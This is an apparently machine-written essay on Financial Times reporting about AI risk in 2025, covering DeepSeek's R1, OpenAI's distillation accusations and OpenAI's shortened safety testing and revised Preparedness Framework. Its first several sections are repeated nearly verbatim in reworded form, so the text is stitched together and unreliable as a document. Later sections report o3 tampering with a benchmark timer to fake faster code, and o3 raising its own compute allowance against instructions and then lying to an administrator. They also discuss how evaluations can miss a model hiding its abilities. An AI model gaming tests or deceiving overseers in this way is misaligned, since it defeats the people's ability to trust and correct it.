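# The Financial Times and AI risk in 2025

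## The newspaper and its reporting on DeepSeek

The Financial Times (FT) is a British daily newspaper that has covered business and economics from London since 1888. The Japanese media company Nikkei has owned it since 2015. It had 1.48 million paying readers in 2024, 1.35 million of them digital subscribers, according to *Financial Times reports global revenue boost to £540m for 2024* (Tobitt, 2025). Most subscribers read it through corporate deals.

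Readers without a subscription meet a paywall, but FT stories still reach them through other outlets. The Financial Times sells licences to republish its articles, and papers such as the Irish Times print some of them in full. The FT's Chinese site carries others. News agencies and rival outlets also report the FT's scoops in their own words, sometimes in firmer terms than the original.

In April 2024 the FT also signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI, a company it reports on. The agreement lets OpenAI show attributed summaries and quotations from FT journalism in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI may also train its models on the paper's archive, according to the Benton Institute's *The Financial Times and OpenAI strike content licensing deal* (2024). The FT therefore had a commercial tie to OpenAI when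 it published the most disputed of its DeepSeek stories, which relies on OpenAI's word for an accusation against DeepSeek.

"AI risk" here covers dangerous models, weak oversight, rivalry between states and financial loss. The DeepSeek coverage was mostly about rivalry and money.

### The profile, the crash and the commentary

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, founded in 2023 by Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. R1 is open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, and its licence allows others to train their own models on its output.

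Olcott and Wu (2025) profiled the company for the FT four days later in *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley*. They reported that Liang had begun buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) in 2021, before the US started to restrict their sale to China. A business partner remembered him as "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted a cluster of 10,000 chips and could not explain why. Ma (2025) quoted this passage in English in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*.

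The Chinese site Huanqiu ran an abridged translation of the FT profile, *外媒:中国AI模型震惊硅谷* (2025), which preserves more of the argument. When Washington cut off China's access to the best chips, other Chinese companies had to learn to get more out of weaker ones, which Liang's engineers already knew how to do. They had trained an open model with 671 billion parameters on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for $5.6 million. Ritwik Gupta, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, told the FT that whoever trains a model first must spend heavily, while those who follow can do it faster and for less. The FT also warned that US companies were building huge clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which might reopen the gap.

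Investors paid more attention to the $5.6 million. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of value, which *What is China's DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, 2025) describes as a stock market record. The Nasdaq lost 3% and the S&P 500 1.8%. The FT later put the whole day's loss at $1 trillion, so Nvidia accounted for almost three fifths of it. The timing is a little odd, because DeepSeek had published the cost figure in December, with its earlier model V3, and R1 had been out for a week. But DeepSeek had become famous by that Monday, and its app had just reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

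As the sell-off began, the Financial Times' *DeepSeek changes rules of AI's great game*, a commentary by John Foley, compared DeepSeek to the "China shock", the flood of cheap Chinese goods that ruined some industries in rich countries and left households there with more to spend. Foley wrote that Nvidia might suffer, as might the hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres), which were about to invest almost $300 billion in a year on the belief that more hardware makes better AI. He expected ordinary businesses to gain, since most of them need a model that is cheap and good enough. Though he hedged about DeepSeek's potential, he concluded without qualification that the race for AI supremacy was "on pause".

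It was not. Nvidia won back 9% the next day. The Financial Times' *Big Tech is moving on from the DeepSeek shock* reported that by mid-February the stock had recovered more than half its loss, largely because the biggest US technology companies had said they would spend even more than expected. The column also noted that the reason for buying chips had changed. Six months earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted training runs costing $100 billion; now he expected the demand to come from models that reason at length when someone uses them. Foley's other idea, that language models were becoming a cheap commodity, held up better, and the column made the same argument.

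### What OpenAI told the FT about distillation

On 29 January the FT published a story, still argued about, on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer writes a program that sends the stronger model a great many questions through its API (the interface through which software uses a model) and stores the answers. The developer then trains the weaker model to give the same answers. The weaker model picks up the stronger one's format, tone and some of its skill without receiving its parameters.

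Distillation saves money by reusing work that another company has paid for. AI companies hire people to teach their models how to answer well, which is slow and expensive. A model that learns from the finished answers gets that "human feedback step for free", as Gupta told the FT. OpenAI hid the actual chain of thought of its reasoning model o1 from users, but Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, thought the step-by-step answers o1 did show could still be enough to help train a rival.

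Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025) carried the FT story at length. According to its headline and first sentence, OpenAI said it had found evidence that DeepSeek used its models to train a competitor. The second sentence makes a weaker claim, that OpenAI had seen "some evidence" of distillation, "which it suspects to be from DeepSeek". A person with direct knowledge added that in 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated and blocked accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI declined to give details of the evidence. DeepSeek, on holiday for the lunar new year, did not reply.

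Bloomberg had broken the news of the investigation. According to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leave through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and believed the accounts had links to DeepSeek. This was the most specific claim anyone made at the time, but it didn't cover what DeepSeek then did with the data.

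OpenAI used softer words elsewhere, telling Semafor in *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) that it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models. The Zimbabwe Independent's *Chinese firms 'distilling' US AI models to create rival products, warns OpenAI* noted that OpenAI's more general statement, about Chinese companies "and others", did not name DeepSeek. Others were less careful. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke on Fox News of "substantial evidence" but produced none. *OpenAI says Chinese companies are trying to use US models* (Chadwick, 2025) said without qualification that OpenAI "has evidence", crediting the FT, but it also quoted Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, who said that nobody without OpenAI's or DeepSeek's data could tell whether the claim was true.

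Outsiders could see one clue in the answers of DeepSeek's model, which some experts told the FT suggested training on text from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. But by 2024 people had been posting ChatGPT's answers widely on the web for two years, and a model trained on web pages would learn from them even if DeepSeek never queried OpenAI's models. The clue is therefore consistent with either deliberate use of OpenAI's models or ordinary training on web pages.

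Many people's first response was to laugh, as in 404 Media's headline *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*. The FT story noted more soberly that The New York Times and prominent authors were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission. This is a fair argument about hypocrisy, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleged. The legal complaints also differ, since the publishers allege breach of copyright and OpenAI alleges breach of contract. The FT was in an unusual position because it had licensed its content to OpenAI, while other publishers said OpenAI had taken theirs. Still, its story covered the lawsuits and included industry insiders who called distillation common practice in both countries, so it is hard to accuse the paper of simply passing on a business partner's grievance.

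### Checking "The global AI race"

The FT then published a feature, "The global AI race: Is China catching up to the US?", which The Irish Times reprinted in full under licence as *The global AI race*. Its sources disagreed. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called the two countries "neck and neck". Helen Toner, a policy analyst and former OpenAI board member, saw another fast follower that had yet to push the frontier itself. Amodei feared that China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses of AI and take a commanding lead. Companies also give this kind of fear as one reason for releasing models faster.

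The feature calls the technology dual-use but says little about what R1 could help people do. It mentions no safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do or help with dangerous things, although early ones existed. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* cites two security companies. Enkrypt AI found R1 four times as likely as o1 to write malware and other insecure code, and Palo Alto Networks found DeepSeek's safeguards relatively easy to get around. Both companies sell protection against such things, so their findings call for some caution. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and this seems to me a more direct danger than the market fall.

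## The newspaper and its reporting on DeepSeek

The Financial Times (FT) is a British daily newspaper that has covered business and economics from London since 1888. The Japanese media company Nikkei has owned it since 2015. It had 1.48 million paying readers in 2024, 1.35 million of them digital subscribers, according to *Financial Times reports global revenue boost to £540m for 2024* (Tobitt, 2025). Most subscribers read it through corporate deals.

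Readers without a subscription meet a paywall, but they can still find Financial Times stories elsewhere. The FT sells licences to republish its content, and papers such as the Irish Times print some articles in full. The FT's Chinese site carries others. News agencies and rival outlets also retell the FT's scoops in their own words, sometimes with more certainty than the original.

In April 2024 the FT signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI that lets ChatGPT show attributed summaries and quotations from FT journalism, according to OpenAI's *We're bringing the Financial Times' world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024). The Benton Institute's *The Financial Times and OpenAI strike content licensing deal* (2024) reports that the deal also covers training models on the FT's archive. So when the FT relies on OpenAI's word for an accusation, as it does in the most disputed of its DeepSeek stories,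 it has a commercial tie to the accuser.

"AI risk" here covers dangerous models, weak oversight, rivalry between states and financial loss. The DeepSeek coverage was mostly about rivalry and money.

### The profile, the crash and the commentary

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, started in 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. R1 is open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, and its licence allows them to train other models on its output.

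Four days later, the FT profiled the company in *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley* (Olcott and Wu, 2025). The profile reported that Liang had begun buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) in 2021, before the US started to restrict their sale to China. A business partner remembered "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted a cluster of 10,000 chips but could say little about why. Ma (2025) quoted this passage in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*.

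The Chinese site Huanqiu ran an abridged translation of the profile, *外媒:中国AI模型震惊硅谷* (2025), which preserves more of the argument. When Washington cut off access to the best chips, Liang's engineers already knew how to get more out of weaker ones, while other Chinese companies had to learn. His engineers had trained an open model with 671 billion parameters on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for $5.6 million. Ritwik Gupta, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, told the FT that whoever trains a model first must spend heavily, while those who follow can do it faster and for less. According to the profile, US companies were also building enormous clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which might reopen the gap with their Chinese rivals.

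Investors paid more attention to the $5.6 million. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of value, a stock market record according to *What is China's DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, 2025). The Nasdaq lost 3% and the S&P 500 1.8%. The FT later put the day's total loss at $1 trillion, so Nvidia accounted for almost three fifths of it. The timing is a little odd, because DeepSeek had published the cost figure in December with its earlier model V3, and R1 had been out for a week. But by that Monday DeepSeek had become famous, and its app had just reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps.

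As the sell-off began, John Foley compared DeepSeek to the "China shock" in a Financial Times commentary, *DeepSeek changes rules of AI's great game*. The China shock was the flood of cheap Chinese goods that ruined some industries in rich countries but left households there with more to spend. Foley thought Nvidia and the hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres) might suffer. The hyperscalers were about to invest almost $300 billion in a year on the belief that more hardware makes better AI. Ordinary businesses would gain, since most of them need a model that is reliable and good enough. Foley hedged about DeepSeek's potential but concluded without qualification that the race for AI supremacy was "on pause".

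But Nvidia's stock regained 9% the next day. The Financial Times' *Big Tech is moving on from the DeepSeek shock* reported that by February it had recovered more than half its loss, largely because the biggest US technology companies had said they would spend even more than expected. The column also noted that the reason for buying chips had changed. About six months earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that training a leading model would soon cost $100 billion. Now he expected the demand to come from complex tasks such as reasoning. Foley's other idea, that advanced AI was about to become cheap, held up better, and the column largely agreed with it.

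### What OpenAI told the FT about distillation

On 29 January the FT published the story that people still argue about. It concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer writes a program that sends the stronger model many questions through its API (the interface through which software uses a model) and stores every answer. The developer then trains the weaker model to give the same answers. The weaker model learns the stronger one's format, tone, and some of its skill without receiving its parameters.

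AI companies hire people to teach their models how to answer well, which is slow and expensive. A developer who trains on those models' answers gets "this human feedback step for free", Gupta told the FT. This is harder with reasoning models, because OpenAI hid o1's actual chain of thought from its users. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, thought that the step-by-step answers o1 did show could still be enough to help train a rival.

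Report's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model* (2025) carried the FT story at length. In the headline and first sentence, OpenAI says it found evidence that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to train a competitor. The second sentence makes the weaker claim that OpenAI had seen "some evidence" of distillation, "which it suspects to be from DeepSeek". A person with direct knowledge said that in 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft had investigated and blocked accounts they believed to be DeepSeek's. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence, and DeepSeek, on holiday for the lunar new year, did not reply.

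Bloomberg had broken the news of the investigation. According to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leave through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. This was the most specific claim anyone made at the time, though it did not cover what DeepSeek did with the data.

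OpenAI used softer words elsewhere. It told Semafor that it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models (*OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, 2025). The Zimbabwe Independent's *Chinese firms 'distilling' US AI models to create rival products, warns OpenAI* noted that OpenAI's more general statement, about Chinese companies "and others", did not name DeepSeek. Others were less careful. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke on Fox News of "substantial evidence" but produced none. Chadwick (2025), in *OpenAI says Chinese companies are trying to use US models*, wrote that OpenAI "has evidence", and credited the FT. The same article quotes Anthony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, who said that an outsider without OpenAI's data or inside knowledge of DeepSeek's training could not be sure whether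 the claim was true.

The only evidence outsiders could see was in the answers DeepSeek's model gave. Some experts told the FT that these suggested training on text from OpenAI's GPT-4. But by 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT's answers, and a model trained on web pages will absorb them even if its developer never queries OpenAI's models, so the evidence doesn't show whether DeepSeek had queried them.

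Critics replied that OpenAI had done the same to everyone else. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* made the charge in its headline, and the FT story noted more soberly that The New York Times and prominent authors were suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek did it. The legal complaints also differ, since the publishers allege breach of copyright and OpenAI alleges breach of its terms of service. The FT was in an unusual position because it had sold OpenAI access to its journalism, while other publishers said OpenAI had taken theirs. Still, its story covered the lawsuits and included industry insiders who called DeepSeek's alleged practice common in both countries, so it is hard to accuse the FT of simply passing on a business partner's grievance.

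### Checking "The global AI race"

The FT then published a feature, "The global AI race: Is China catching up to the US?", which The Irish Times reprinted in full under licence as *The global AI race*. Its sources disagreed. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called the two countries "neck and neck". Helen Toner, a policy analyst and former OpenAI board member, considered China a fast follower that had yet to push the frontier itself. Amodei feared that China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses of AI and take a commanding lead. Companies also give this kind of fear as one reason for releasing models faster.

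The feature quotes a description of AI as the "ultimate dual-use technology" but includes little about what R1 could help people do. It mentions no safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do or help with dangerous things, although some early ones existed. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* cites the security company Enkrypt AI, which found R1 four times as likely as o1 to write malware and other insecure code, and Palo Alto Networks, which found DeepSeek's safeguards relatively easy to get around. Both companies sell security, so their findings call for some caution, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

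The feature gives $5.6 million as DeepSeek's claimed cost for "the final training step for R1", but the figure comes from the technical report on V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek later trained further to make R1. Mok explains that V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, or about 57 days, and that DeepSeek multiplied those hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million. The cost of R1's own training was not known until September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on the model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, it was $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

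The feature gave V3's $5.6 million cost as R1's, about nineteen times the $294,000 spent on the final step of turning V3 into R1. The FT could not have known the $294,000 figure in January, but its profile and its story of 29 January had both correctly attributed the $5.6 million to V3. The error hardly matters to anyone asking what R1 cost from scratch, since the two sums total less than $6 million. It matters more to anyone who hopes that expense will limit who can build reasoning models, because once a good base model is free to download, adding reasoning to it costs only about $300,000.

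The feature did warn that $5.6 million left out infrastructure and earlier training runs, but those omissions are large. Mok notes that the 10,000 older Nvidia A100 chips DeepSeek reportedly bought would alone have cost close to $80 million, and that experts told Reuters the total investment could exceed $1 billion. Comparing the cost of renting chips for one run with the price of an American company's data centres therefore proves little. Computing time is a better comparison, and it shows a large and believable saving. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, noted that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 30.8 million GPU-hours, eleven times as many as V3, even though V3 looked like the stronger model.

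The feature made a clearer mistake about price. It said DeepSeek charged 1.4 cents per million generated tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against $2.80 for Meta's largest models, which would make DeepSeek two hundred times cheaper. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists 1.4 cents as the price for input that the system has recently processed and can fetch from a cache. Text generated by the same chat model cost 28 cents per million tokens, a tenth of the feature's figure for Meta. TechNode's *DeepSeek V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025) reports that these rates were an introductory offer for V3 that ended on 8 February. After that, a million generated tokens cost about $1.09, roughly two and a half times cheaper than the feature's figure for Meta.

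### The distillation claim since then

DeepSeek's researchers responded in exchanges with the referees of the Nature paper, stating that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers, so it can develop its own methods without examples to imitate. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature's reporter that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had refereed the paper. He could not be completely sure, but other labs' replication attempts suggested to him that the method worked well enough without OpenAI's help.

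This is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need distillation to make R1 reason. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek did not use it, because the company has not published its training data. The denial also covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek conceded that the base model, which was trained on web text, will have taken in whatever AI-generated text was there.

OpenAI returned to the matter on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (Arámburo, Dey and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that OpenAI had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its access restrictions through third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs automatically, for distillation.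 This accusation goes well beyond "some evidence", since it specifies a group of people, a method and a purpose. But it describes "ongoing efforts", so it bears more on DeepSeek's later conduct than on how R1 was developed, and the passages Reuters quoted contain no logs or volumes. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global. These are the first large numbers in the dispute, but they combine all three companies and so are not DeepSeek's total. With this accusation, a second company had alleged that DeepSeek was extracting outputs from its own model.

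In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They alleged that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since late 2024 to generate synthetic data for training R1, which went further than what OpenAI or Anthropic had alleged in February. The date matches what Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw. The allegation contradicts what DeepSeek told Nature's referees only if the data included reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. If the data contained only answers from Claude or ordinary chat answers, both statements could be true. It is unclear how independent the finding is, because Caixin Global describes OpenAI and Anthropic as strong supporters of the investigation.

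The agencies also concluded that the campaign makes DeepSeek's claim of tiny computing needs false. This does not follow, because DeepSeek counted the hours its own chips ran for V3's final training, and borrowed data would not change that count. It would mean that the low cost depended on other companies' spending, which is roughly what Gupta had told the FT about followers.

The Chinese business magazine Caixin reported in its February 2025 cover story, reposted in Global Neighbours' *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI*, that industry experts dismissed the accusation because models typically learn from public data. That argument addresses the GPT-4 clue but not the blocked accounts. How much distillation explains is also disputed. The US agencies called it "the core" of the six developers' strategy, according to Caixin Global, whereas Tunstall thought DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning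 was probably good enough to work without OpenAI's examples. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that US companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

Some Silicon Valley companies defend distillation. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers to leave ordinary distillation alone and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures. Meta and Microsoft co-signed it. Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly spotted the suspicious accounts in 2024.

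## The April 2025 report on OpenAI's safety testing

DeepSeek's R1 added to the competition OpenAI faced from Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. On 11 April 2025 the FT published a story by Cristina Criddle about how this competition was affecting OpenAI's safety evaluations. Eight people familiar with the process told her that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was putting too little time and money into them. Staff and outside groups had "just days" to evaluate a new model, down from months. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised the story the same morning, and Goldbach transcribed it on his blog in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025).

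Criddle's main example was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI hoped to release the following week. Some testers had less than a week with it, compared with six months for testers of GPT-4, released in 2023. One person testing o3 told her that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and called the hurry "a recipe for disaster".

People had complained about OpenAI's priorities before. Jan Leike, its former head of alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with the leadership over safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Criddle's story was more specific, with durations and descriptions of particular tests. Most of her sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many had worked on o3 themselves. Two former OpenAI researchers spoke under their own names. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now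 leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, pointed out that no regulation required companies to tell the public about dangerous capabilities. Steven Adler, who according to Frazier and Adler's podcast for Lawfare once led OpenAI's dangerous-capabilities testing, spoke about a promise he thought the company might have broken.

### Less time, older models and unfinished versions

The story combines three complaints: testers had less time, OpenAI ran its most demanding misuse tests only on older models, and it tested versions that differed from the ones it released.

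Testers need time because a model's first score is usually too low. They give the model a set of tasks, such as finding a security hole in a server, and look at where it fails. It may lack the skill, or it may have had a poor prompt or the wrong tools. So the testers improve the prompt and the scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and try again), then rerun the tasks. Testers who have to stop after a round or two will underestimate what the model can do.

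The complaint about older models concerns fine-tuning, which in safety evaluations means training a finished model further on selected data to find out what a misuser could get it to do. Testers might collect specialised virology data, train the model on it, and check whether the model can help make a virus more transmissible. OpenAI had committed to such tests in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. In that version, OpenAI (2023) promised to evaluate "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", without any safeguards, before, during and after training.

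According to Criddle, OpenAI had kept this promise only in a limited way, by fine-tuning an older and less capable model. It had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after the same treatment. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o. That result doesn't establish an upper limit for o3-mini, since a stronger model may improve more when fine-tuned on the same data. Adler told the FT that if OpenAI was not following through, the public deserved to know. People familiar with the tests said they were expensive because they required outside experts, new data sets, engineers and computing power.

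The last complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its training is complete, and then went on improving the model. Further training can give a model new skills or make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the test results may not apply to the version the public gets. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this "bad practice". How much it matters depends on how much the model changed after the test, which outsiders could not check.

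### A capability that took two months to find

Someone who had tested GPT-4 told Criddle that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into the testing, which lasted about six months. This is the best argument in the story for longer tests. If GPT-4's testers had been given only one week, as some of o3's testers were, OpenAI would have released the model without knowing about those capabilities.

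It is also one person's recollection, and the Financial Times does not identify the capabilities or explain why they took so long to find. The testers may have needed two months of trial and error, or they may have had other jobs and logged in only occasionally. By 2025, testers also knew much better where to look because of what had been found in earlier models.

Calendar time doesn't measure effort either. Before releasing o3, OpenAI had red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) spend about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help from its models. Twenty-five people working forty-hour weeks could do that in a week, while two would need three months. The red-teamers flagged 309 unsafe conversations, and OpenAI calculated that its automatic monitor would have blocked all but four. But OpenAI acknowledged that this calculation left out attackers who change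 their approach after being blocked. Finding out what such attackers can do takes repeated attempts, each depending on the last, so a short test leaves less room for them and adding people helps less.

### OpenAI's reply and the o3 evaluations

OpenAI told the FT that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automation. It said there was no agreed recipe for methods such as fine-tuning, but that its own were the best it could do and its reports described them openly. It also said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said OpenAI had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

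So OpenAI agreed that testing had become shorter and disputed only that it had become worse. Automation justifies some of the cut in testing time, since a computer can rerun thousands of known questions overnight. But it is much less useful for finding dangers that nobody has written a question about yet, and the GPT-4 tester's discoveries sound like dangers of that kind.

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April, five days after the story. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), gives the length of testing for only one outside group. METR, a research non-profit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, worked on the models for 15 days. That is longer than the "less than a week" in Criddle's story, but she gave that figure for only some testers. The US and UK government institutes also had early access, but the card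 does not give their dates.

METR published its own results the same day. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quoted METR as writing that the evaluation took place "in a relatively short time" and with "simple agent scaffolds". METR also wrote that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. Many readers took this as confirmation of the FT story. But on 27 April TechCrunch added a clarification that METR had not meant it had less time for o3 than for the earlier o1. The clarification survives in a reworded copy, All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. METR's remark therefore supports the claim that testers were short of time, but not that they had less time than a few months earlier. In February, METR had received a GPT-4.5 checkpoint only a week before release. If anything, its position had improved since then,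 though it still had far less than the six months that GPT-4's testers had.

In 15 days, METR estimated that o3 could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, which was more than METR had projected from earlier models. It also found that o3 cheated in about 1% of attempts across all tasks. In one test, o3 had to make code run faster on a graphics chip, but in 5 of 24 attempts it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by replacing the timer so that it would record an implausibly short time.

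METR warned that its tests might not reveal a model that was deliberately hiding what it could do, though it did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. It called testing before release "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". Another month with the finished model would not have solved this problem, because testers would also need to examine models during development and read their internal reasoning.

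Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 would raise its own computing allowance from 100 credits to 500 after being told not to change it, and then lie about it to an administrator. Apollo planned up to five runs of each sabotage test, but "operational constraints" left some tests with a single run and some o3 tests with no results. Apollo therefore called its assessment a conservative lower bound. A rushed schedule or technical trouble could explain the gaps, but the card does not specify the cause.

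According to the card, METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of both models, which is what Criddle's sources had complained about. But OpenAI also wrote that outside assessors received the final launch candidates, and that it ran a last round of automated tests on these itself. That round should have caught a large change in anything the automated tests measure, though it would not have repeated the slower human work.

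The card also weakens the complaint about fine-tuning a little. OpenAI had given o3 itself extra training to make a "helpful-only" version that hardly ever refuses, and used that version in several dangerous-capability tests. The helpful-only version scored above 20% in every category of a test on planning a biological attack, while the launch version refused all the operational questions. But training a model not to refuse does not necessarily train it in virology, and the 2023 promise covered versions built for each kind of misuse. OpenAI conceded that further fine-tuning could bring out more than its tests had found.

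This matters more for o3 than for a weaker model. OpenAI decided that o3 fell below its High threshold for biological risk, the level at which it requires special safeguards before release. But it also wrote that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats, which would cross that threshold. When a model is that close, even a modest underestimate of its abilities could lead OpenAI to misclassify it. OpenAI had still added some protection, including the monitor that the red-teamers tested.

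### The revised Preparedness Framework

OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, the day before it released o3. The new version changes the promise that Criddle had accused OpenAI of neglecting in her story. It is 21 pages long, so OpenAI had almost certainly begun work on it before the story appeared.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers should still approximate the most a misuser could get out of a model, with refusals removed and the best available scaffolds. But how far they go now depends on the access a misuser would have, for example "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI does not release the weights (trained parameters) of its leading models, so the framework no longer clearly requires it to test fine-tuned versions of them. The change log does not include this among its twelve key changes, and refers only to "more detail" on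 how OpenAI brings out a model's capabilities.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes a post on X in which Adler wrote, "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." Given the change log, "quietly" is fair. The change itself has a reasonable justification, since someone who can only send a model questions cannot retrain it at will, and testing a version that no outsider could build might exaggerate the danger. OpenAI also says it may evaluate a model again if it later lets customers fine-tune it. However, a thief could fine-tune stolen weights. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss, whoever the attacker is, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for the tests in 2023.

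The revision also divides the tests into automated evaluations, which every model covered by the policy goes through, and "deep dives", which an internal committee can recommend if it wants more evidence. Deep dives include work by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. OpenAI explains in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs tests that keep up. It gave the FT much the same argument, which is now written into policy. The policy sets no minimum testing period, so OpenAI could give an outside tester three days without breaking it.

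Another new clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The conditions are stricter than these reactions suggest, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

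The change to OpenAI's release limit was smaller than it sounds. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now release "high risk" ones with suitable precautions. But the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if its safeguards lowered the score to medium. OpenAI did cut back by removing persuasion from its list of tracked risks. It now handles political manipulation through its usage rules and by monitoring how people use its products. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake, while an anonymous safety researcher thought it sensible because persuasion is so hard to test before release.

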